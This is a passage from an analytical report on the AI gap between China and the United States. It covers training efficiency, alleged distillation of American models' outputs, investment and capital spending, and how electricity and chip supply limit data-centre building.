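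Savings per token can also disappear if a model needs more tokens. The table compares results reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, with the average output in thousands of tokens in brackets. V3.2-Speciale is a version that DeepSeek allowed to reason for longer.

| Test | Gemini 3.0 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces (programming rating) | 2,708 (22) | 2,537 (29) | 2,386 (42) | 2,701 (77) |
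| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics, %) | 83.3 (18) | 76.0 (31) | 78.3 (27) | 84.5 (45) |
| GPQA Diamond (science, %) | 91.9 (8) | 85.7 (8) | 82.4 (7) | 85.7 (16) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, %) | 37.7 (15) | 26.3 (15) | 25.1 (21) | 30.6 (35) |

Speciale matched Gemini at programming, but used 3.5 times as many tokens to do it.

Chinese developers do seem to get more from their training compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about seven times V4 Pro's pretraining compute, and V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5's capability 8.5 months later. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, ordinary progress over those months explains a factor of 2.2. The remaining factor of about three is near the top of the range that the lag requires. That factor is shaky because V4's figure leaves out reinforcement learning, and because two American models, Grok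 4 and GPT-5, apparently differed in efficiency by even more.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It usually goes like this:

1. The developer collects questions in an area where it wants its model to improve.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
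3. It throws out bad answers by running the code, comparing them with known solutions or asking another model to grade them.
4. It fine-tunes the student on the rest, often followed by reinforcement learning.

If the question is *x* and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, fine-tuning adjusts the student to reduce

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p_{\text{student}}(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

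Training a student model on a teacher model's answers makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The training needs only the text of those answers, so a customer of an American company can do it.

A developer that owns the teacher model can train a student better than one that sees only the teacher's answers. V4 Pro learned from DeepSeek's own specialist models in mathematics, programming and other fields. V4 Pro wrote its own answers, and DeepSeek compared the probabilities that it and the specialists gave every possible next token. American companies don't sell the full set of these probabilities for their closed models.

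Under good conditions, a model can learn skills well from other models' answers. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models and then used their answers to train one general model. The general model did almost as well as each specialist in its own field, and reinforcement learning closed the remaining gap. This is close to a best case, because the specialists and the general model all started from the same pretrained model.

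Broad knowledge is harder to pass on. V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, is comparable to V4 Pro at reasoning when given more time to reason, but it has less knowledge. A few billion tokens of teacher answers can't cover the trillions of tokens used for pretraining. Even ten billion would equal only 0.03% of V4 Pro's pretraining data. The student still needs an expensive pretraining run, and Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent.

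Chinese developers can also make training data without American models' outputs. DeepSeek had an AI agent write 4,417 tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget, each with a program to check the solution. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% at the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62%. Reinforcement learning on these tasks substantially improved results on three other tests of tool use. Because a program checks the solutions, a model can learn from its own successful attempts even if no better model is available.

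### The evidence on distillation

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation attacks. According to the legal site Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and blamed Chinese developers, while Google described one attack of 100,000 queries. These companies compete with the developers they accuse, but they can also see the traffic to their own models better than anyone else.

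The strongest accusation came in September, when the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get round restrictions on Chinese customers. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", Osmonbekov reports.

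The published advisory gives stronger evidence that distillation happened than that it was the core. It describes how the companies got the outputs, but it doesn't measure how much their models improved. Some of its details can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek released V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3, but their dates would still be wrong.

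*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach appeals to developers who are short of compute because they pay for an expensive answer once and can use it repeatedly. Other projects used older American models, including a February 2026 paper that used GPT-4o, then almost two years old, to write plans for teams of AI agents. Using an older model's outputs can save work, but it is unlikely to bring a new model close to the current frontier.

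An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. The timing fits the official's view, since the lag fell sharply after late 2024, when the alleged campaigns were under way. But developers everywhere were also learning to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning then.

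If distillation accounted for all of the unexplained factor of three, it would make a difference of about five months to the lag. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the factor must come from engineering and published research. Nobody has the data to determine how much each contributed.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek's estimate of V3's training cost made the company famous. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) gives 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The estimate is believable for what it covers, since Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP works out to about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, a normal speed for an H800.

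But this is only the price of renting chips for one successful run, and it leaves out salaries, earlier experiments, failed attempts and the work that turned V3 into R1. Among the three developers Denain and Wu studied, final runs made up between 10% and 23% of research compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research compute cost $25 million to $58 million for every $5.6 million spent on final runs. That is still very cheap by American standards.

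The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the data that DeepSeek got through distillation. The tokens themselves would have cost little. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists Kimi K3's output price as $15 per million tokens, and at that price ten billion tokens cost $150,000. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek's large saving came from skipping research that an American company had already paid for.

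### The advantage of going second

Even without distillation, a developer that is behind learns a lot from what others publish. V4 uses the Muon optimiser, a training method that independent researchers published in 2024 and Moonshot later adapted for large models. It also uses a technique called an attention sink, for which DeepSeek cites OpenAI, among others. Its way of learning from specialists builds on published work too. Sometimes a result is useful even when the method is secret. Once OpenAI showed with o1 that longer reasoning gives better answers, other developers knew the idea was worth devoting chips to.

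Denain and Wu's figures give a rough idea of how much research compute this saves. A developer that spent as much on final runs as OpenAI did in 2024 would need $2.1 billion of research compute if it divided its budget like MiniMax, or $3.9 billion if it divided it like Z.ai, instead of $5 billion. So a follower might save between a fifth and just over half of its research compute, which corresponds to one to four months in the lag formula. This saving overlaps with the effect of distillation, so the two can't simply be added.

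The advantage also shrinks as a follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Chinese developers publish detailed reports and release their models' parameters, so American companies can copy their efficient training methods within months. The leading American developers keep most of their methods private. Chinese companies have to guess at them, and the models' outputs are some of the best clues they have.

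### Does efficiency mean that chips don't matter?

A shortage of chips gives a developer reason to use them efficiently, but so does wanting to save money, as American developers do. Efficiency alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer is short of chips.

How a developer uses the compute it saves is more informative. DeepSeek built a bigger model, V4 Pro, whose pretraining took about three times as much compute as V3's. If it had enough compute, it could have settled for an equally good model that took less to train. *DeepSeek-V3.2* had already attributed that model's narrower knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" and said that DeepSeek would use more compute for pretraining. The same report found that performance kept improving as DeepSeek put more compute into reinforcement learning, which by then used over 10% as much as pretraining. This suggests that an extra chip would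 still be very valuable to DeepSeek.

Kimi K3's price is also consistent with a shortage of chips. DeepSeek sold R1 far below American prices, but Moonshot didn't offer K3 at a discount, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. A company without enough chips to serve more customers has little reason to attract them with low prices. But K3 is also a much larger model and may simply cost more to run.

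### What the new restrictions should reveal

The September advisory recommends that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had argued in April that models built on distillation may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The national-security site Just Security doubts that technical defences will deter Chinese developers and wants sanctions. In November the remote-access rule restricted the supply of rented chips as well. The different explanations for China's progress predict different results:

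- If American outputs matter most, and companies really can cut them off, new Chinese models should disappoint fairly soon, because developers can turn answers into fine-tuning data within months. Software engineering and work as agents should suffer most. Mathematics should suffer less, because programs can check many of the answers.
- If chips matter most, the effect should come later, during 2027 and beyond, with smaller training runs or longer waits between major models.
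- If engineering and published research matter most, neither restriction should change the lag much.

The two restrictions came only ten weeks apart, which makes their effects hard to separate, but comparing companies might help. The chip rule applies to ByteDance, whose Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was the top Chinese model on Arena in March, but ByteDance isn't among the six companies that the agencies accused. If the accused companies fall behind ByteDance, that would be some evidence that they had relied on American outputs, but it would be weak, because ByteDance has more money than most of them and may have distilled American models without getting caught.

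Models that American developers test but don't release would make a better comparison, since outsiders can't train on their answers. If Chinese developers match those models as quickly as they match public ones, distillation can't be the main reason they keep up.

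## Investment and revenue

In 2025, private investors put 23 times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones. The 2026 ratio for capital spending, which pays for most of the chips, is closer to 5 or 6 to 1. If both sides could buy the same chips at the same prices, their compute would eventually settle at that ratio. If they also shared algorithms, Chinese models would be seven or eight months behind, according to the formula used earlier. China's smaller budgets could therefore produce a lag of about the observed size even without export controls.

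### What the 23-to-1 ratio counts

Stanford HAI estimates that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures cover venture capital and similar private deals for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The gap was proportionally much wider in generative AI, which includes chatbots, at $163.6 billion to $1.5 billion.

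The figures leave out bank loans, shares sold on a stock exchange and what established companies spend from their own profits, so they understate China's AI funding. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent develop models in-house and pay for them with income from advertising, shopping and games, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to raise money from investors, and the figures include that money.

Chinese government guidance funds are missing too. These are state-backed funds meant to make a profit and serve official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that they invested $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. Such totals are open to dispute because they depend on which companies count as AI companies and whether they measure money announced or money invested. Spread evenly over 24 years, $184 billion is about $8 billion a year, and adding that to China's private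 investment would reduce the ratio from 23 to 14. Recent spending may be well above the average, but much of the total predates ChatGPT.

China also announced a $138 billion state venture fund in 2025. Chan says one of its main targets is robots and other physical uses of AI. Even if the fund spent all its money on AI over five years, that would be about $28 billion a year. Alibaba and Tencent together spent about $20 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026.

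The US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. This total isn't comparable with the guidance funds, which buy stakes in companies rather than products or services under contract.

Adding private investment to capital spending can count the same money twice. If investors give OpenAI $10 billion, OpenAI pays it to Microsoft for cloud computing, and Microsoft buys chips with it, the same $10 billion appears as investment in OpenAI, revenue for Microsoft and capital spending by Microsoft.

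### Capital spending in 2026

Capital spending is what a company pays for things it will use for years, such as servers and buildings. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. Alibaba and Tencent spent 131.9 billion yuan in the same quarter, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI，资本开支双双激增* (2026). Tencent spent more than six times as much as it had a year earlier.

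That comparison excludes ByteDance, which is privately owned. ByteDance was discussing raising its 2026 capital spending to as much as $70 billion, over twice the 2025 figure, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026). The table's annual figures for China are based on Alibaba and Tencent spending at their third-quarter pace all year, plus ByteDance spending of $35 billion in the low figure, about the same as in 2025, and $70 billion in the high figure.

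| Kind of money | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 111 |
| Capital spending, third quarter of 2026, without ByteDance | $210 billion | $20 billion | 11 |
| Capital spending, all of 2026, with ByteDance | $720–740 billion | $114–149 billion | 5–6.5 |

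The last row probably makes China's position look better than it is. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reports that Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, called the company's payments in the second and third quarters abnormally high. The American total also leaves out SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and plans to spend up to $88 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But some of the American spending has little to do with AI. About $28 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the third quarter went to businesses other than its cloud.

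The United States has 8 to 11 times as much compute as China, so Chinese companies seem to get less compute for each dollar. Smugglers' margins or weaker chips could explain this. But some of the difference is probably due to timing, because today's compute was bought over several years and Chinese spending has only recently jumped. For example, Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter. Without advance payments for compute it would have been plus 16.9 billion, so Tencent had paid about 86 billion yuan ahead of delivery.

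### Money or chips?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said "money has never been the problem for us" in a remark quoted by IFP, and blamed the bans on advanced chips instead. But Liang also founded the hedge fund that paid for DeepSeek, so he needed outside investors less than most founders do.

China's largest technology companies can also raise money easily. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) reports that ByteDance set out to borrow $20 billion in 2026 and lined up $29.6 billion. The interest rate starts at 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark for dollar loans, down from 0.85 points on ByteDance's earlier foreign borrowing. Banks would charge ByteDance more if capital were scarce for it. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba raised HK$80 billion, about $10 billion, by selling new shares in August and said it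 would spend all of it on AI.

Their reaction to the new remote-access rule is better evidence. On 19 November, the day it took effect, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that changing policies on compute around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term compute target of 20 gigawatts and its planned investment. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that growth in the cloud business may slow from 53% to between 30% and 45%. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the restrictions had reduced the advanced compute available to Chinese companies, whether rented or built overseas, and that Tencent's next model might take longer as a result. If money were the main limit, these companies would have little reason to cut their budgets when chips became harder to get.

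Still, Alibaba had other reasons to spend less. Its profit fell 75% in the June quarter after heavy spending on AI infrastructure (BNN Bloomberg, *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending*, 2026), and its free cash flow in the following quarter was minus 34.5 billion yuan. Alibaba may find it easier to blame export controls than to tell investors that its original plan was too expensive.

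ByteDance's co-founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told staff that the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier, but not before 2029 or 2030. According to 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026), he stressed data, saying that ByteDance pretrained its language models on a dataset several orders of magnitude smaller than those of its frontier competitors. That comparison is hard to take literally, because DeepSeek collected 33 trillion tokens. But his remarks suggest that ByteDance's leaders don't expect $70 billion to close the gap quickly.

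Chinese start-ups had much less money than their American rivals. Investors put $1.5 billion into Chinese generative AI in 2025, less than a tenth of OpenAI's cloud bill for the year. Stanford HAI gives annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $53 million for Z.ai, compared with $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic in early 2026. Both American figures have grown a great deal since. Chinese developers earn little partly because they give away their models' parameters, so customers can run the models without paying them. Their low prices also helped them win users but brought in less from each one.

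Z.ai, at least, found it easier to raise money in 2026. By September it was raising $5 billion through shares and convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). That is 23 times the annual research compute budget that Denain and Wu found in its accounts. A shortage of money may well have limited Z.ai before then, but with $5 billion it would be more likely to run short of chips than money.

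### What an extra $10 billion would buy

Leading Chinese developers have an average of 130,000 B300-equivalents of compute each, and the roughly $10 billion that Alibaba raised in its share sale could buy more. Alphabet spends about 65% of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking and the rest on data centres. With the same split, about $6.5 billion of the money Alibaba raised would be available for chips.

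The table shows the result for different chips. IFP's figures for the H20, 1.3 million chips for $16 billion, imply about $12,300 per chip. The B300 price of $50,000 is an assumption based on the cost of servers with eight advanced chips. The H200 prices are the earlier guess of $30,000 and the roughly $60,000 that a Chinese university paid. The last two columns use the lag formula with the earlier growth rates of 15-fold and fivefold a year.

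| What the developer can buy | B300-equivalents added | Months gained if algorithms are shared | Months gained if algorithms arrive late |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300s at $50,000 | 130,000 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| H200s at $30,000, with no quota | 87,000 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| H200s at $60,000 | 43,000 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| H20s at the 2025 price | Up to 35,000 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| A fifth of Huawei's 2026 production | 12,000–32,000 | 0.4–1.0 | 0.7–1.6 |

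With unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips, $10 billion would double the developer's compute. If it had to rely on Huawei chips, the same money would shorten its lag by only an eighth to a third as much. The H200 and H20 rows are somewhat optimistic because the assumed prices mostly exclude the rest of the server. IFP also notes that the H20 is better at inference than its processing speed suggests, so the table understates its usefulness for serving customers.

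The Huawei row doesn't depend on a price, because Huawei's production is limited. If a rich developer outbids its rivals for the chips, the rivals get fewer. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that ByteDance was already giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget in May.

The same $10 billion would do much less for an American developer than for a Chinese one, provided the Chinese developer could buy the chips. It would add 130,000 B300-equivalents to an American average of 1.37 million, which is worth only about two weeks if both sides share algorithms.

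### From revenue to compute and back

A developer with a better model attracts more paying customers. It can spend their money on compute, which helps it serve more people and train the next model. A simple version of this loop is

$$R_{t+1} = m\,(sR_t + K)$$

where *R* is yearly revenue, *s* is the share of revenue spent on compute, *K* is compute bought with outside money, and *m* is the revenue that each dollar of compute brings in the following year. Without outside money, revenue grows only if *m* times *s* is more than one.

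OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and had annualised revenue of $25 billion early in 2026, so its *m* was about 1.5. At that ratio, its revenue would keep growing without new investment if the company spent more than 65% of its revenue on compute, leaving at most about a third for salaries and everything else. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute and had $53 million of revenue, so its *m* was about 0.25. It would shrink without outside money even if it spent all its revenue on compute. These estimates are crude because the periods don't match and revenue doesn't come only from last year's compute.

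Large Chinese companies can fund this stage with money from their other businesses. Alibaba's AI lab and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, taking in about 0.3 yuan for each yuan spent. Its cloud business made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan. AI spending reduced ByteDance's profit in the first half of 2026, but the company still made $20 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

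A shortage of chips interrupts the loop, because a company can't serve customers it lacks the compute for. Tencent's (腾讯控股) results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), attributes faster growth in cloud revenue partly to assigning more compute to model services and chip rental.

### Will American spending pay off?

The American companies are using up their cash as well. In the 12 months to the end of the third quarter, the four big cloud companies had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier. Only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter itself. Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending.

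Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centres seven to 40. If all four companies divide their spending as Alphabet does, and their data centres last 20 years on average, $730 billion of capital spending will cost them about $92 billion a year in depreciation, on top of electricity and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of only $44 billion in early 2026.

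Cloud revenue is more encouraging. Sales at Microsoft's Azure grew 48% in a year to $33.2 billion a quarter, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). The increase is worth about $43 billion a year, twice the annual depreciation on Microsoft's $170 billion of spending. But some cloud customers are AI companies spending their investors' money, so part of this revenue could disappear if investors lost confidence. Growth is also slowing in the older businesses that help pay for AI. Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11%, its slowest rate since the company began reporting it separately in 2022.

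If American companies cut back and the spending ratio fell permanently from 5 to 2.5, China's lag would shrink by three to five months, but slowly, because the United States would keep the chips it already has. Chinese companies might have to cut back too, as their investors have similar doubts. Shares in Tencent and Alibaba fell sharply on 19 November after Tencent reported its spending.

So far American companies plan to spend more. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more in 2027", and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably reach a trillion dollars together. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October, but this was because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

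## Electricity, permits and the pace of building data centres

A well-funded American developer can still wait years for a building with enough electricity. Chinese developers can get electricity far more easily, but they don't have enough chips to make much use of it. Cheap power therefore does little to shorten China's lag today. In the United States, the main shortage has alternated between power and chips, and in 2026 chips seem to have been the tighter limit for most developers.

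### Capacity and demand

People who expect China to win on energy often point to its new power plants. According to the website *US vs China*, China added 429 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51. The American figure is slightly high; the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) put it at 48.6 GW (Utility Dive, 2025). For later years, the table uses Chinese government data reported by AFP (2026), American data from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high in 2026* (2026) and the China Electricity Council's forecast, reported in 廖's *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告* (2026).

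| Capacity added (GW) | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 429 | 48.6 | 9 |
| 2025 | 543 | 53 | 10 |
| 2026, forecast | Over 400 | 86 | About 5 |

The ratio should halve in 2026 if American companies build everything they plan. They may build less, since in 2025 they added only 53 GW of the 63 GW the EIA expected.

These figures count each plant's maximum output, so a solar farm counts in full even though it generates nothing at night. The China Electricity Council, an industry body, expects the new 400 GW to provide about 100 GW of effective capacity, about as much as it expects peak demand to grow. In the United States, half of the planned additions are solar and 28% are batteries, which store electricity but don't generate any. If solar farms average a quarter of their maximum output and wind farms a third, and the 6.3 GW of new gas plants run constantly, the new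 American plants would together average about 21 GW.

China already had a large reserve of generating capacity, though. Its total capacity was 4,010 GW in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026), about three times the American total. Excluding wind and solar, it should have about 2,150 GW by the end of the year. The council expects demand on the main grids to peak at 1,570 to 1,630 GW, according to 青山's *中电联:预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过4亿千瓦* (2026). Not all of the difference is spare, because plants need maintenance and rivers run low. Some provinces in the southwest, centre and east may run short during summer peaks, but the council expects other regions to cover nearly all of the shortfall. In 2025 China moved 998 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) between regions, according to 丁, 孙 and 杨's *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*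 (2026).

China used 10,400 TWh of electricity in 2025, 5% more than the year before (Xinhua, *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025*, 2026). The United States used 4,195 TWh, according to Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. China's increase of about 495 TWh was slightly more than the 485 TWh used by all the world's data centres, as estimated by the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

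Estimates of how much electricity each country's data centres use vary widely, especially for China. ARI gives a range for 2024. E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* reports figures from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank. McCarthy (2026), *Data centers use more power in the US*, gives the Energy Institute's figure for the United States. The institute's figure for China follows from the shares of world demand in BOFIT (2026), which are 40% for the United States and 26% for China.

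| Data-centre electricity use (TWh) | Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 2024 | 184–231 | 140 |
| International Data Center Authority | 2025 | 256 | 74 |
| Energy Institute | 2025 | 313 | About 200 |

The Energy Institute's world total is far above the IEA's, so the two evidently count different things. But even the Energy Institute's high figure for China is only about 2% of the country's electricity, while American data centres take 7% of American generation. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected that data centres' annual electricity use would grow by 240 TWh in the United States and 175 TWh in China between 2024 and 2030. Spread evenly, the Chinese increase is 29 TWh a year. China's total electricity consumption ordinarily grows by that much in about three weeks. In the United States, data centres accounted for about half of the growth in electricity demand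 in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

### What one gigawatt runs

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that by December 2025 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts. That is about two kilowatts for each chip and the equipment around it, so one gigawatt would run about 500,000 GB200s. This equals about 500,000 B300-equivalents, because the two chips do 8-bit arithmetic at roughly the same speed. Older chips do less with the same power, so OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 came to about 690,000 B300-equivalents, or 360,000 per gigawatt.

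A one-gigawatt site running constantly uses 8.76 TWh a year. The table shows the share of each country's 2025 electricity consumption that various users would take if they ran constantly. The low end of each developer's range is based on two kilowatts per B300-equivalent, and the high end is based on OpenAI's average.

| | Power (GW) | Share of US electricity | Share of Chinese electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
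| Stargate Abilene, December 2025 | 0.2 | 0.04% | – |
| A one-gigawatt site | 1 | 0.21% | 0.08% |
| Average leading American developer | 2.7–3.8 | 0.6–0.8% | – |
| Average leading Chinese developer | 0.26–0.36 | – | 0.02–0.03% |
| Alibaba's long-term target | 20 | – | 1.7% |

Neither country is running out of electricity for AI nationally. The difficulty is that a developer wants a gigawatt, about what 800,000 American homes use, in one place, all day, within a year or two. Large AI data centres also tend to be near cities. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, found that 19 of the 21 under construction in the United States were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. These data centres are also hard to supply because their demand can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA.

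### Why cheap power helps China so little

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, chips included, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or $40 billion to $50 billion for a gigawatt. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a gigawatt data centre would cost about $700 million a year. Getting that electricity free would save enough to buy 14,000 B300 chips a year at $50,000 each, under 3% of the chips on the site, and a Chinese developer couldn't legally buy them.

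*US vs China* cites a Goldman Sachs projection that China will have about 400 GW of spare grid capacity by 2030, which would run 200 million Nvidia B300 chips at two kilowatts each. Huawei's entire output for 2026 is equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 B300s.

Cheap power makes inefficient chips less of a drawback. RAND estimates that it takes three Huawei Ascend 910Cs to match one Nvidia B200. If each chip drew the same power, the Huawei chips would use three times as much electricity per calculation. That is probably too high, since weaker chips usually draw less power. Even if they did use three times as much, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need only 0.4 to 1 GW, at most 1% of the effective capacity China expects to add that year.

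The electricity bill would be manageable as well. A Huawei data centre with the computing power of the one-gigawatt Nvidia site would need 3 GW on this assumption. If its electricity cost half as much per kilowatt-hour as the Nvidia site's, its bill would be about $1.05 billion a year, $350 million more than the Nvidia site's. A developer that can't get Nvidia chips would willingly pay that, but its main difficulty would be getting 1.5 million Ascend chips.

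Beijing has also been trying to slow some construction. According to the IEA, senior officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment in data centres, and companies have cancelled many projects. This suggests that buildings and power are not China's main shortage, although some of the cancelled projects may have been bad ones. Power would matter more if Chinese factories began making chips by the million, or if Washington allowed large chip exports to China. China could then put the chips to use faster than most countries.

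### Why American sites wait

An American data centre needs a grid connection, transformers to lower the voltage, and enough generating capacity to supply it. The IEA puts typical waits at two to three years for transformers and about five for gas turbines. Grid connections can take five to ten years in many places. *US vs China*, citing the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts the wait for a transformer at 143 weeks in the United States and 48 in China.

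These waits overlap, so the longest one sets the opening date. If a transformer will take 143 weeks to arrive, getting a permit in 20 weeks instead of 70 may not bring the opening forward. This is one reason it's hard to say how many months any single obstacle adds.

Developers can avoid much of the queue by planning well. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, compared with 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. The 147-megawatt first phase at Abilene took 13 months. Their estimates exclude land permitting and planning before construction, and include sites that generate their own power.

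Developers will pay a lot to save time. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, out of a total value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity costs it $441 million. The ordinary electricity tariff is therefore a poor guide to how scarce power is, because a developer may care little whether it pays 8 or 12 cents per kilowatt-hour but a great deal about whether it can connect to the grid this year.

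On-site gas plants are the clearest sign of this. Kauf counts 47 GW of them in the American project pipeline, and the IEA's satellite tracking shows that about a fifth of the projects have started clearing land or building. Bypassing the grid this way is expensive because the owner has to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, to keep it running reliably. Turbines are also scarce, partly because orders rose 70% in 2025. The IEA doubts that on-site power is necessarily faster at scale and expects only 15 to 27 GW of it worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States.

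China has some influence over these waits. The IEA notes that a few producers, notably in China, supply critical inputs for some of the electrical equipment. ARI says China processed 99% of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023. Beijing could therefore slow the construction of American data centres by restricting exports of these materials, much as US restrictions on chip exports slow construction in China.

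### Chips or power?

The Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026) argues that chip production has become the tightest limit on American computing power, whereas in 2024 and 2025 the most common limit was electricity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again.

Prices support this. Computing power normally gets cheaper as better chips come out, but renting an H100, a chip from 2023, now costs more than it did several years ago. If developers had chips sitting idle for want of electricity, they would have little reason to bid up the rent on old ones. However, a high rent for chips that are already plugged in could also reflect a shortage of power, because the customer is renting the electricity and the building as well. The state of the factories is therefore better evidence:

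- TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which make the most advanced AI chips, went from about 70% of capacity in early 2025 to around 100% or more by the end of the year. TSMC even put off maintenance to keep them running. New factories take two to four years to build.
- Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less for phones and computers. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.
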